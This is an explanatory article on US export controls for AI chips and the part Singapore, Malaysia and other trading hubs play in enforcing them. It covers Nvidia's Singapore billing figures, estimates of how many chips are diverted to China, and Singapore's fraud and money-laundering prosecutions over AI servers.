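# Singapore and other trading hubs in the enforcement of AI chip controls

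## How AI chip controls work and what a trading hub does

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train and run large AI systems, mainly to keep China from acquiring large amounts of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs controls on civilian and dual-use exports, writes the rules, but much of the trade they govern runs through companies, ports and data centres in other countries. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates play a large part in this trade for their size. They are trading hubs (also called entrepôts), states through which much trade passes on its way elsewhere.

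A buyer in China who cannot get a US licence for a server has a reason to look for a company in a trading hub that can order the same server without one. To the supplier, that company looks like an ordinary customer in a friendly state. Delivering controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed is called diversion, and US officials have few ways to detect it once the goods have left the supplier. A restraint agreement, an international agreement that limits who may build or run the most powerful AI systems or how much computing power they may use, would face the same difficulty. Its members would need to know where the chips are and who is using them, and small states that do not design the chips hold some of that information in their records.

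### What needs a licence

The controls cover data-centre chips and the computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces both controls to a rule of 7 October 2022. The US control list numbers the chips 3A090 and the computers 4A090, and related entries cover similar products in other categories. The entry for computers matters because few customers buy these chips on their own. A typical AI server holds eight of them, wired together to work as one machine.

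BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. That is well above 4,800, the main threshold in the October 2023 version of the controls. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of about 127,000.

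Whether a seller needs a licence depends first on the destination. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' group of countries under a US arms embargo. Sales to that group, to Macau and to some other groups of countries need a licence. Sales that need a licence can still be approved. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows BIS to consider licence applications for sales to China of chips in the same class as Nvidia's H200 case by case. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau total no more than half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

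Since November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this applies wherever the buyer is located. An exporter therefore cannot rely on the address alone when the recipient is in Singapore, the Emirates or Malaysia, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

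For most of this period, a Singapore company could take delivery of AI servers without a licence if its parent was Singaporean but not if its parent was Chinese. Inspecting a shipment would not reveal this difference, because it depends on who owns the buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A rule of November 2026 has since added a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

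### How US law follows the goods

US export controls still apply after goods leave the country. The part of BIS's regulations titled *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers all US-origin items "wherever located". A server that leaves California for Singapore is still subject to US rules if its owner sends it on two years later.

Most advanced AI chips, however, are made in Taiwan. BIS controls these through the foreign direct product rule, which has three conditions. First, the item must be of a controlled kind, such as a 3A090 chip or a 4A090 server. Second, it must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Practically every advanced AI chip meets this condition, because no leading chip factory runs without American equipment or software.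 Third, the item must be going to a covered destination, which for AI chips means any location worldwide. The law firm note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide reach. A chip can therefore remain under US jurisdiction as it goes from Taiwan to a server plant in Malaysia and on to a customer in Singapore, without ever entering the United States.

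Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and the parties involved. Three kinds of event can trigger the requirement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. In ordinary trade language, a re-export sends previously exported goods on to a third country, but BIS uses the term for any shipment of an item under its jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. The end user is the person or company that will hold and use the goods, so a resale between two companies in Singapore can be regulated even if the server never leaves its rack. Under US law, an export that passes through Singapore on its way to Malaysia counts as an export to Malaysia.

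The United States imposes these export controls unilaterally, meaning that it sets them on its own authority and other states have not agreed to enforce them. The regulations allow BIS officials to carry out investigations abroad, as well as post-shipment verifications, which are visits after delivery to check that the goods are at the location and with the party named in the paperwork. The officials must act with due care in a foreign jurisdiction and, as far as possible, consistently with the host government's laws. In practice, a US officer who wants to enter a warehouse in a hub needs the owner's consent or the help of the local authorities. The US government can cut off supply on its own, for example by putting a company on the Entity List, the BIS list of parties to whom nobody may send controlled goods without a licence.

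### The route of one server

The gap between the legal claim and the ability to enforce it is easiest to see by following a single server. In this example, the server has eight Nvidia chips, and its paperwork lists a data centre in Southeast Asia as the destination. Real sales may skip or repeat some steps.

Nvidia, in California, designs and sells the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Nvidia knows better than anyone how many chips exist, but it is far from where they end up. Its staff may never handle the chips they invoice. They see an order and a payment from the direct customer, usually a server maker, and whatever that customer reports about the final user.

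A server maker such as Super Micro or Dell installs the chips in a chassis with processors, memory and network cards. Its workers handle every part and can record the serial numbers. It also keeps a record of the company that placed the order and, if its sales staff asked, the declared end user. The company that orders the servers pays for them but may not be the end user.

Many orders go through a distributor, which buys from the maker and resells to smaller customers. If the maker ships directly to the customer, the distributor never sees the servers, but it knows what it paid for them, who is paying it, and from which bank. The distributor should ask questions when a company founded a few months ago offers to pay in advance for millions of dollars' worth of servers, though the margin it earns on the sale gives it a reason not to.

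The buyer in the hub may be a data-centre operator with a building and a power contract, or a trading company with a rented office that signs a statement naming itself as the end user and then resells the servers. The trading company holds both the purchase and resale contracts and knows the real customer, but the supplier sees only the purchase contract. The state where the company is registered can usually obtain the resale contract, because it can demand the company's accounts, look up its directors and order its bank to produce payment records.

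The goods next go to a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. Its workers have no reason to open the crates they move. The shipping papers give them a description of the goods, the weight, the declared value and the name of the consignee, the party due to receive the goods. They may notice that the delivery address is another forwarder's warehouse, or that the customer has changed the destination at the last minute. They do not see the price of the onward sale. Customs officers work from much the same papers but also have the power to open the crates.

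At the end of the route, a data center operator installs the server and supplies it with power and cooling. Technicians there could read the serial number off the case. But the operator often owns only the building and rents space to the server's owner, who rents computing time to a customer who never sees the hardware and may be in another country. An inspector can therefore locate the server without learning who is using it.

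Nobody on this route sees the goods, the paperwork and the payments together, yet much of the liability in US export law depends on what each party knew. One of the ten general prohibitions in the BIS regulations forbids going ahead with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a forwarder or distributor cannot escape liability simply by ignoring the signs. But a prosecutor still has to show what information the firm had, and the evidence is usually in the country where the firm does business.

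### What a hub has power over

People often speak of chips "going through" Singapore or Malaysia, and the phrase covers at least five different activities.

| Activity | What happens | What the hub's authorities have within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | A company in the hub buys and pays; the goods may go straight to another country | The company, its directors and its bank records |
| Transit | Goods pass through on the same vessel or vehicle without entering the domestic market | The goods, for a short time, and the carrier's papers |
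| Transshipment | Goods pass through in the same way but change vessel or vehicle | The goods, the port or airport operator and the forwarder |
| Re-export | Goods arrive from abroad and their owner sends them on to a third country | The goods, the owner, and import and export declarations |
| Remote access | A customer uses chips over a network, for example by renting them in a foreign data centre | The data centre, its operator and the rental contracts |

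A hub can act against goods on its territory and companies registered there, but only under its own laws. Goods billed to a company in the hub may never arrive there, in which case customs officers have nothing to seize. Nvidia's reported sales to Singapore, for example, record where it sends invoices, and most of the hardware goes elsewhere. The hub can still act against the company. If its managers lied to a supplier about the end user, prosecutors can charge them with fraud without relying on US export rules, and fraud is the charge in Singapore's server case.

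In transit trade, by contrast, the goods physically pass through the hub, but the seller and the buyer may both be foreign, and the goods may leave within hours. Customs laws commonly require less information about such cargo than about imports, partly because a port that required more would lose business to its neighbours. A hub can require more by statute, as Malaysia did when it introduced a permit for AI chips.

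A hub has the most opportunity to enforce controls on re-exports, because an owner, a declaration and the goods are all present at once. But its customs officers enforce the hub's own list of strategic goods, which may differ from the American list. If an item is not on the local list, a trader who sends it to China may break US law without breaking local law. The US regulations provide only that complying with one country's rules does not excuse anyone from complying with the other's, and they cannot oblige the hub to help enforce US controls.

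Customs powers are no use against remote access, because only data crosses the border. US law did not cover it for a long time either. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. A Chinese company that could not buy a server could rent one abroad, and Chinese companies have used data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand to train their models, according to *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026). BIS (2026) said its November 2026 rule was meant to bring the protections for remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. A hub has ample power over data centres on its own soil, at least through permits for land and electricity. To police their customers,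 it would need a law requiring the rental of computing power to foreigners to be licensed or reported, which laws on the movement of goods do not do.

### Weak links or partners

One view is that hubs are the weak links in enforcement. They earn money from traffic through port fees, freight, banking and data-centre investment, and they inspect little of it because inspection slows it down. The hub would bear the cost of a stricter regime, while most of the benefit would go to the United States, whose rule it is. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes a similar view, placing Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil among countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, which makes sense only if their governments could do more than they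 do.

On the other view, hubs are indispensable partners because they have the company records, customs powers and courts with authority over the people involved, which the chip-supplying state lacks on their territory. They also have a reason to cooperate, since a hub that suppliers no longer trust will find it harder to buy chips for its own data centres. Singapore's government presents itself as such a partner. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes its statement that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent or violate other countries' laws. In that statement, the government disapproves of evasion but does not promise to enforce another state's export controls.

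Both sides can agree on a hub's legal powers but disagree about whether its government will use them when the only law at stake is foreign and the business is profitable. Evidence would include who started an investigation (local officials, or the US government and the press), whether it reached the real end user, and whether later shipments were handled differently. The answer may also vary by activity, since a state that quickly prosecutes false invoices may still let sealed crates through its airport unopened.

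## What Singapore's share of Nvidia's billing shows

The best-known figure in the argument over Singapore is the $7.7 billion that Nvidia's accounts show it billed customers there in the quarter that ended on 27 October 2024. This was 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and only the United States had a larger share. The figure is based on invoices, and most of the goods invoiced went somewhere other than Singapore. Some US lawmakers took Singapore's share as a sign that chips were reaching China through Singapore.

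### The figures in Nvidia's filings

Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which is roughly calendar 2024, lists $23.7 billion of its $130.5 billion in revenue as billed to Singapore. The amount billed to Singapore had grown about tenfold in two years, from $2.3 billion, while Nvidia's total revenue had grown about fivefold.

The 22 per cent comes from Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in the quarterly filing for October 2024. For the quarter to July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Singapore billing of $10.1 billion, up 80 per cent on a year earlier. Wccftech quoted the filing for the same period, which put Singapore at 22 per cent of revenue for the quarter and 21 per cent for the half-year. The figures for the remaining quarters were calculated by subtraction and division, using the total revenue Nvidia lists for each. Those marked "about" were calculated from rounded numbers.

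| Period | Billed to Singapore | Nvidia's total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | $2.3bn | $27.0bn | 8% |
| Fiscal 2024 | $6.8bn | $60.9bn | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | $23.7bn | $130.5bn | 18% |
| Quarter to October 2023 | $2.7bn | $18.1bn | 15% |
| Quarter to January 2024 | $2.3bn | $22.1bn | 11% |
| Quarter to April 2024 | about $4.0bn | $26.0bn | about 16% |
| Quarter to July 2024 | about $5.6bn | $30.0bn | about 19% |
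| Quarter to October 2024 | $7.7bn | $35.1bn | 22% |
| Quarter to January 2025 | $6.3bn | $39.3bn | 16% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | about $9bn | $44.1bn | about 20% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | $10.1bn | $46.7bn | 22% |

Singapore's share of Nvidia's billing varies considerably from quarter to quarter. The well-known figure of 22 per cent was a high point, and the share fell to 16 per cent the next quarter before rising again.

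### What "billing location" measures

Nvidia sorted its revenue in these figures by billing address. That address usually belongs to a direct customer, meaning a server maker, a distributor or a firm that assembles systems to order. Cloud companies and other final users often buy through these firms. For example, an American cloud company might order servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer that buys its chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia would send the invoice to Singapore and count all of the revenue there, even though the chips would travel from Taiwan to a server plant in Mexico and the finished servers would go to Texas.

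Nvidia wrote in its fiscal 2025 report that customers use Singapore to "centralize invoicing" while the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere". It put shipments to Singapore at less than 2 per cent of the year's revenue. The total also includes products that need no licence, such as gaming cards.

According to Fortune, Nvidia stated in August 2025 that US-based customers accounted for 99 per cent of the "controlled data center compute revenue" billed to Singapore in the latest quarter. Even if the whole $10.1 billion had been controlled hardware, customers based elsewhere would have accounted for only about $100 million. This is reassuring if the US-based customers are cloud companies that run the chips themselves, but much less so if they include server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which sell to buyers all over the world.

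The series ends in July 2025 because Nvidia changed how it reports revenue by location. Since the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it has reported revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and its *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 has no line for Singapore. Nvidia said it made the change because headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from. Its filing for the quarter to April 2026 uses the same method.

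Nvidia also recalculated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for fiscal 2025. Under the new method, customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for $4.4 billion. At least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore must therefore have come from companies based in those three places. This supports Nvidia's account that foreign groups use Singapore as a billing address.

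The recalculation also raised China's figure, from $17.1 billion by billing address to $25.0 billion by headquarters. On net, Nvidia therefore billed about $7.9 billion of sales to Chinese-owned customers at addresses outside China and Hong Kong. Nvidia does not report how much of this it billed to Singapore, and the sales may have been lawful. Gaming cards and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, did not need a licence for China during that year. But the billing figures did not show a large group of Chinese buyers, and the US licence rule for Chinese-owned companies depends on where a company is headquartered.

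Neither method shows where a chip is. When a Singapore trading company buys a server from Dell, Nvidia's customer is Dell, so the headquarters method counts Nvidia's sale as American whatever the trading company does with the server.

### The lawmakers' letter and the replies

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled leading American ones, and US officials wanted to know how it had got its chips. On 29 January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the administration to tighten controls on shipments through third countries with a high risk of diversion. They gave Singapore as an example, citing its 22 per cent share of Nvidia's billing and Nvidia's own account that most of the shipments had gone to users outside Singapore. They said countries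 like Singapore should face "strict licensing requirements" unless they were willing to crack down on transshipment to China.

Goods must enter Singapore to be transshipped there, and Nvidia had written that most shipments linked to its Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". The lawmakers nevertheless treated billing as if it were transshipment. The billing figure does support a different worry, that companies in Singapore were buying billions of dollars' worth of chips under contracts that US officials could not easily inspect, and that some of those companies might have been fronts.

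Nvidia replied that there was "no reason to believe" DeepSeek had obtained export-controlled products from Singapore, according to The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* (2025). The reply reflects what Nvidia knew, which is often only what its direct customers report. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) repeated Nvidia's explanation that large foreign companies were buying through their Singapore offices.

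Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, gave Parliament a fuller answer on 18 February, recorded in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). He said that officials' checks so far put physical deliveries to Singapore at less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's overall revenue. Major enterprises and the government were using most of these products in Singapore. The ministry understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country. Tan said that Singapore enforces its own list of strategic goods, which follows multilateral agreements, and has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. But Singapore would investigate any company that used deception to evade controls it was subject to.

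When members pressed him, Tan explained that the 1 per cent and the 22 per cent referred to the same quarter, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said at the same sitting that there was "nothing unusual or unbalanced" about the gap between billing and deliveries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025) also records his promise to look into the data when a trading partner raises concerns.

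In April the committee's leaders wrote to Nvidia for more useful information. Claims Journal (2025) reported that they wanted details of customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, including who was ultimately using the chips. They singled out Malaysia and Singapore.

### How much a small percentage allows

Nvidia's 2 per cent and Tan's 1 per cent do not conflict, because both are upper limits and they cover different periods. Both are shares of Nvidia's worldwide revenue, which is so large that even a small percentage can be a lot of hardware. Two per cent of fiscal 2025 revenue is $2.6 billion, and 1 per cent is $1.3 billion. The servers in the first of Singapore's server fraud prosecutions were worth about $390 million, less than a third of that 1 per cent. For the single quarter that Tan described, 1 per cent is about $350 million.

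Both numbers may also leave out chips that enter Singapore inside other companies' servers, which is the most obvious route. If Nvidia ships chips to a server plant in Taiwan, it records a delivery to Taiwan, even if the manufacturer then sells the finished server to a company in Singapore. Tan spoke of products "sold by Nvidia" and did not specify whether officials had also counted the chips in such servers. Singapore Customs should have import declarations for the servers, but a declaration that describes the goods only as computers would not identify the chips.

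A low delivery figure also does not show what happened to goods billed to Singapore and delivered elsewhere. A Singapore company can order servers for delivery to Malaysia and have them sent on to China from there. The billing share is therefore consistent with extensive diversion or none. It measures the value of orders placed through Singapore addresses, and an investigator would still have to find out which of those orders, if any, were false.

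### Estimates of total diversion

Researchers have also estimated how many controlled chips reach China from any country. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the most influential estimate in June 2025. In it, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

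CNAS (2025) drew part of its evidence from a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which turned up 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same servers.

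Their model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The later study that borrowed these inputs estimates that there are 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chips per seller, since the high estimate is almost sixty times the low one.

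That later study is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. It covers the whole period to the end of 2025 and counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier arrived at 452,000 by extending the CNAS estimate into 2025.

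Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip diversion. One follows the CNAS approach of counting sellers in China. The other starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all diversion, with a median of 25 per cent, a range chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This means multiplying the known cases by between 1.25 and 10 to estimate the total.

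The Super Micro case and the allegations about the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed make up nearly nine tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list of diversion cases. No court has established either amount. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips reached China, but a finding either way would still change the estimate considerably. Combining the two methods also produced a narrower range than either gave alone, without adding any evidence. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

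These estimates can be compared with Nvidia's accounts because its fiscal 2025 almost coincides with the year the CNAS estimate covers. Two of the cases on Epoch's list imply a price of about $25,000 per H100. At that price, 140,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, which exceeds the maximum Nvidia can have shipped directly to Singapore that year but is only 15 per cent of what it billed there. The Singapore billing could therefore include all of these chips or none of them.

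### Data that would answer the question

Customs records are the most accessible source, if someone compares both ends of a route. A study from September 2026, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, did this for Malaysia and China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them than an exporter in Malaysia does. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with diversion, but it could have other causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold to China through a third country can appear in China's records as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Customs categories also mix AI servers with ordinary ones.

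Trade documents can also reveal individual cases of diversion, though they miss many. C4ADS (2026), a Washington organisation that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records and found a consistent pattern of chip movement. It counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, and it considers its findings almost certainly an undercount.

Serial numbers would connect the records to particular machines. If a server maker disclosed the serial numbers of everything it had sold to a Singapore company, investigators could look for the same numbers in a Malaysian data centre or in a photograph on a Chinese marketplace. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, recommends a related system for shipments. Certified distributors would sell the chips, and approved logistics companies would carry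 them under digital waybills and report to BIS. That would make false shipping papers harder to use, though it would not stop an owner from reselling a server months after a legitimate delivery.

Comparing imports with data-centre inventories would help with those later sales, as the Megaspeed allegations show. According to the reporting that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, and serial numbers would make it a much stronger one by showing whether the missing chips were in storage, in another building or in China. The server makers could supply those numbers, while a hub's government could supply the customs declarations and order an operator to open its data centre for a count.

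## The Singapore server fraud prosecutions

Singapore has one large criminal case over AI servers, and the main charge is fraud. Prosecutors allege that companies in Singapore obtained servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus by falsely claiming that they would be the end users. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. None of the announced charges is for illegal export, and no court has yet ruled on any of them.

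### From the tip to the latest charges

The case began with an anonymous tip about servers leaving Singapore for Malaysia. K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs, said the tip had not come from any foreign government, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The officers were investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025).

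The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was head of sales at Aperia International, part of a group of Singapore technology companies. Li Ming allegedly controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life. Shanmugam told reporters on 3 March that the servers had come from Dell and Super Micro, had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. He did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, and he had asked the American and Malaysian authorities for information.

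By 6 March investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and asked banks for statements to trace the money, according to Chua (2025) in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. A week later prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, Reuters reported in *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. About US$250 million of this related to Wei and Woon and US$140 million to Li, according to Devaraj (2025) in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*. These amounts are the value of the deals, which is much larger than any profit the accused may have made.

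More than a year passed before prosecutors charged anyone else. On 2 April 2026 they charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell's Singapore branch. The alleged conspiracy ran from November 2023 to February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

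In July 2026, prosecutors named Asus as a third supplier, charged four companies and added money-laundering charges, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The police also seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. They allege that Wei paid for the house partly with S$38 million from the fraud.

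On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Shi faces 41 charges, and the companies face another 41 between them.

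| Accused | Role at the time | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
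| Aperia International | Buyer | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Buyer | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Buyer, also in the Aperia group | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of the two companies below | 41 of money laundering |
| Superphi | Later buyer | 6 of money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Later buyer | 35 of money laundering |

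Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). His lawyers said he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The court set pre-trial conferences for them on 14 August. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Neither the police nor the court reporters have given a trial date for any of the accused.

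### What prosecutors have to prove

The fraud charges come under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which covers fraud in contracts for goods and services. Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to get someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. On that description, prosecutors have to show that someone at the buying company told the supplier that the company would be the end user, knew this was false, and said it dishonestly to get the servers. For Wei, Woon and Lim, prosecutors also have to show that the three acted together. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both, though a company can only be fined.

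The statements were partly promises about the future. According to the March 2025 version of the charges, Wei and Woon assured suppliers that the servers would go only to the authorised end users. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies, and that he was one of its employees. A buyer who intended to keep a server but changed plans and sold it six months later has not committed fraud. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of what the accused intended when they placed the order, such as a resale contract signed beforehand or a payment from the next buyer that funded the purchase.

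The prosecution and defence could also dispute the meaning of "end user". Under export rules, a cloud company that owns servers and rents out computing time is usually the end user of those servers, even though its customers do the computing. If an Aperia company had put the servers in a Malaysian data centre and kept control of them, its statement to Dell might have been true. Wei's lawyers have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account and said the transactions required compliance with the rules of several jurisdictions. This suggests they may argue about what their clients understood the suppliers to be asking.

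None of the announced charges alleges that the suppliers went unpaid, which makes them unusual victims. They allegedly lost the chance to refuse a sale that could expose them to US penalties. The defence may argue that a buyer who pays the full price cheats nobody, and prosecutors may answer that the accused lied to gain goods and profits they could not otherwise have had. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

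These charges help prosecutors because they do not require proof of where the servers ended up. If Aperia International promised to keep a server but sold it to another Singapore company, the statement to Dell was false whether the server is now in Johor or Shenzhen. The evidence for that sale is in contracts and bank records that the police can obtain in Singapore.

Shanmugam at first described a broader theory, that customs-related documents might have misstated the servers' final destination, in which case Singapore's own agencies would have been victims of fraud too. Such a case depends on foreign records, because officials have to find out where the goods went. The police had this problem in their parallel investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence of offences by its former chief executive over possibly inaccurate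 declarations, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

### How money-laundering law reaches later buyers

Prosecutors accuse Superphi and NJ Global of money laundering, not of lying to Dell, Super Micro or Asus. They treat the servers themselves as the proceeds of crime. If Aperia International obtained a server by fraud, the server is a benefit of criminal conduct, just as stolen jewellery would be. Under Singapore's 1992 law on confiscating such benefits, a company that acquires one commits money laundering if it knows or has reasonable grounds to believe that the property came from crime.

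AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that the charges against the two companies rest on "reasonable grounds to believe". Prosecutors therefore do not have to show that anyone at Superphi had read Aperia's correspondence with its suppliers. They might rely on an unusual price, the absence of normal warranty papers, or a request to remove labels. Shi's liability rests on the allegation that he consented to the purchases as an officer of both companies. He could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each charge. The companies could be fined S$1 million per charge or twice the value of the benefits, whichever is greater.

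This extends the case to later buyers of the servers. A trader can no longer assume that only the company that signed the supplier's form is at risk, and a reseller has a reason to ask how its seller got the goods. But the charges against later buyers depend on proof of the original fraud. If the court finds that Aperia's statements were true or honestly meant, the servers are not proceeds of crime and these charges fail as well.

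The police have not announced where the 917 servers went after Superphi and NJ Global acquired them, or which chips they contained. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values the purchases at more than US$100 million. That is at least US$109,000 per server, or about half the price of eight H100 chips in the diversion cases that Epoch AI lists. If the true total is close to Boult's figure, many of the servers may have held fewer than eight chips, or chips cheaper than H100s. The number of servers is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power was involved.

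### Why the charge is not illegal export

Singapore's export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, has been in force since 2003. It requires a permit to export goods on a list that Singapore Customs administers. The list covers military goods and dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. It follows the lists agreed by groups of supplier states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use technology.

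The Act applies to transit and transshipment as well as to exports, so Singapore can legally stop listed goods that are only passing through. The permit requirement is narrower for cargo that stays briefly inside a free trade zone, where it mainly covers the more sensitive goods.

Goods that are not on the list can still need a permit under a catch-all clause, which applies when a trader knows or has reason to suspect that the goods are intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that could deliver them. The clause could cover a server bound for a Chinese weapons laboratory but would not cover one that a Chinese technology company wants for training a chatbot, although US controls cover both.

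The American entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them, 3A090 and 4A090, are unilateral, so a server does not need a Singapore permit merely because it needs a US licence. The dual-use list has an older entry that covers fast computers based on their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, the kind used in scientific simulation. A server with eight H100s may be fast enough to need a permit under that entry. Servers built on chips that do nearly all their work at lower precision may fall far below the threshold. Outsiders do not know which server models were involved in the Aperia case, so they cannot tell whether any of them needed a permit.

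The authorities do not seem to have treated this as a strategic goods case. In February 2025 the police said that customs officers were looking into possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, but did not mention the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The authorities have not announced charges under any of the three acts. Fraud carries a much longer prison sentence than a first offence under the strategic goods law, which is punishable by no more than two years. However, that law allows a fine of up to three times the value of the goods, which could be very large for a shipment of AI servers.

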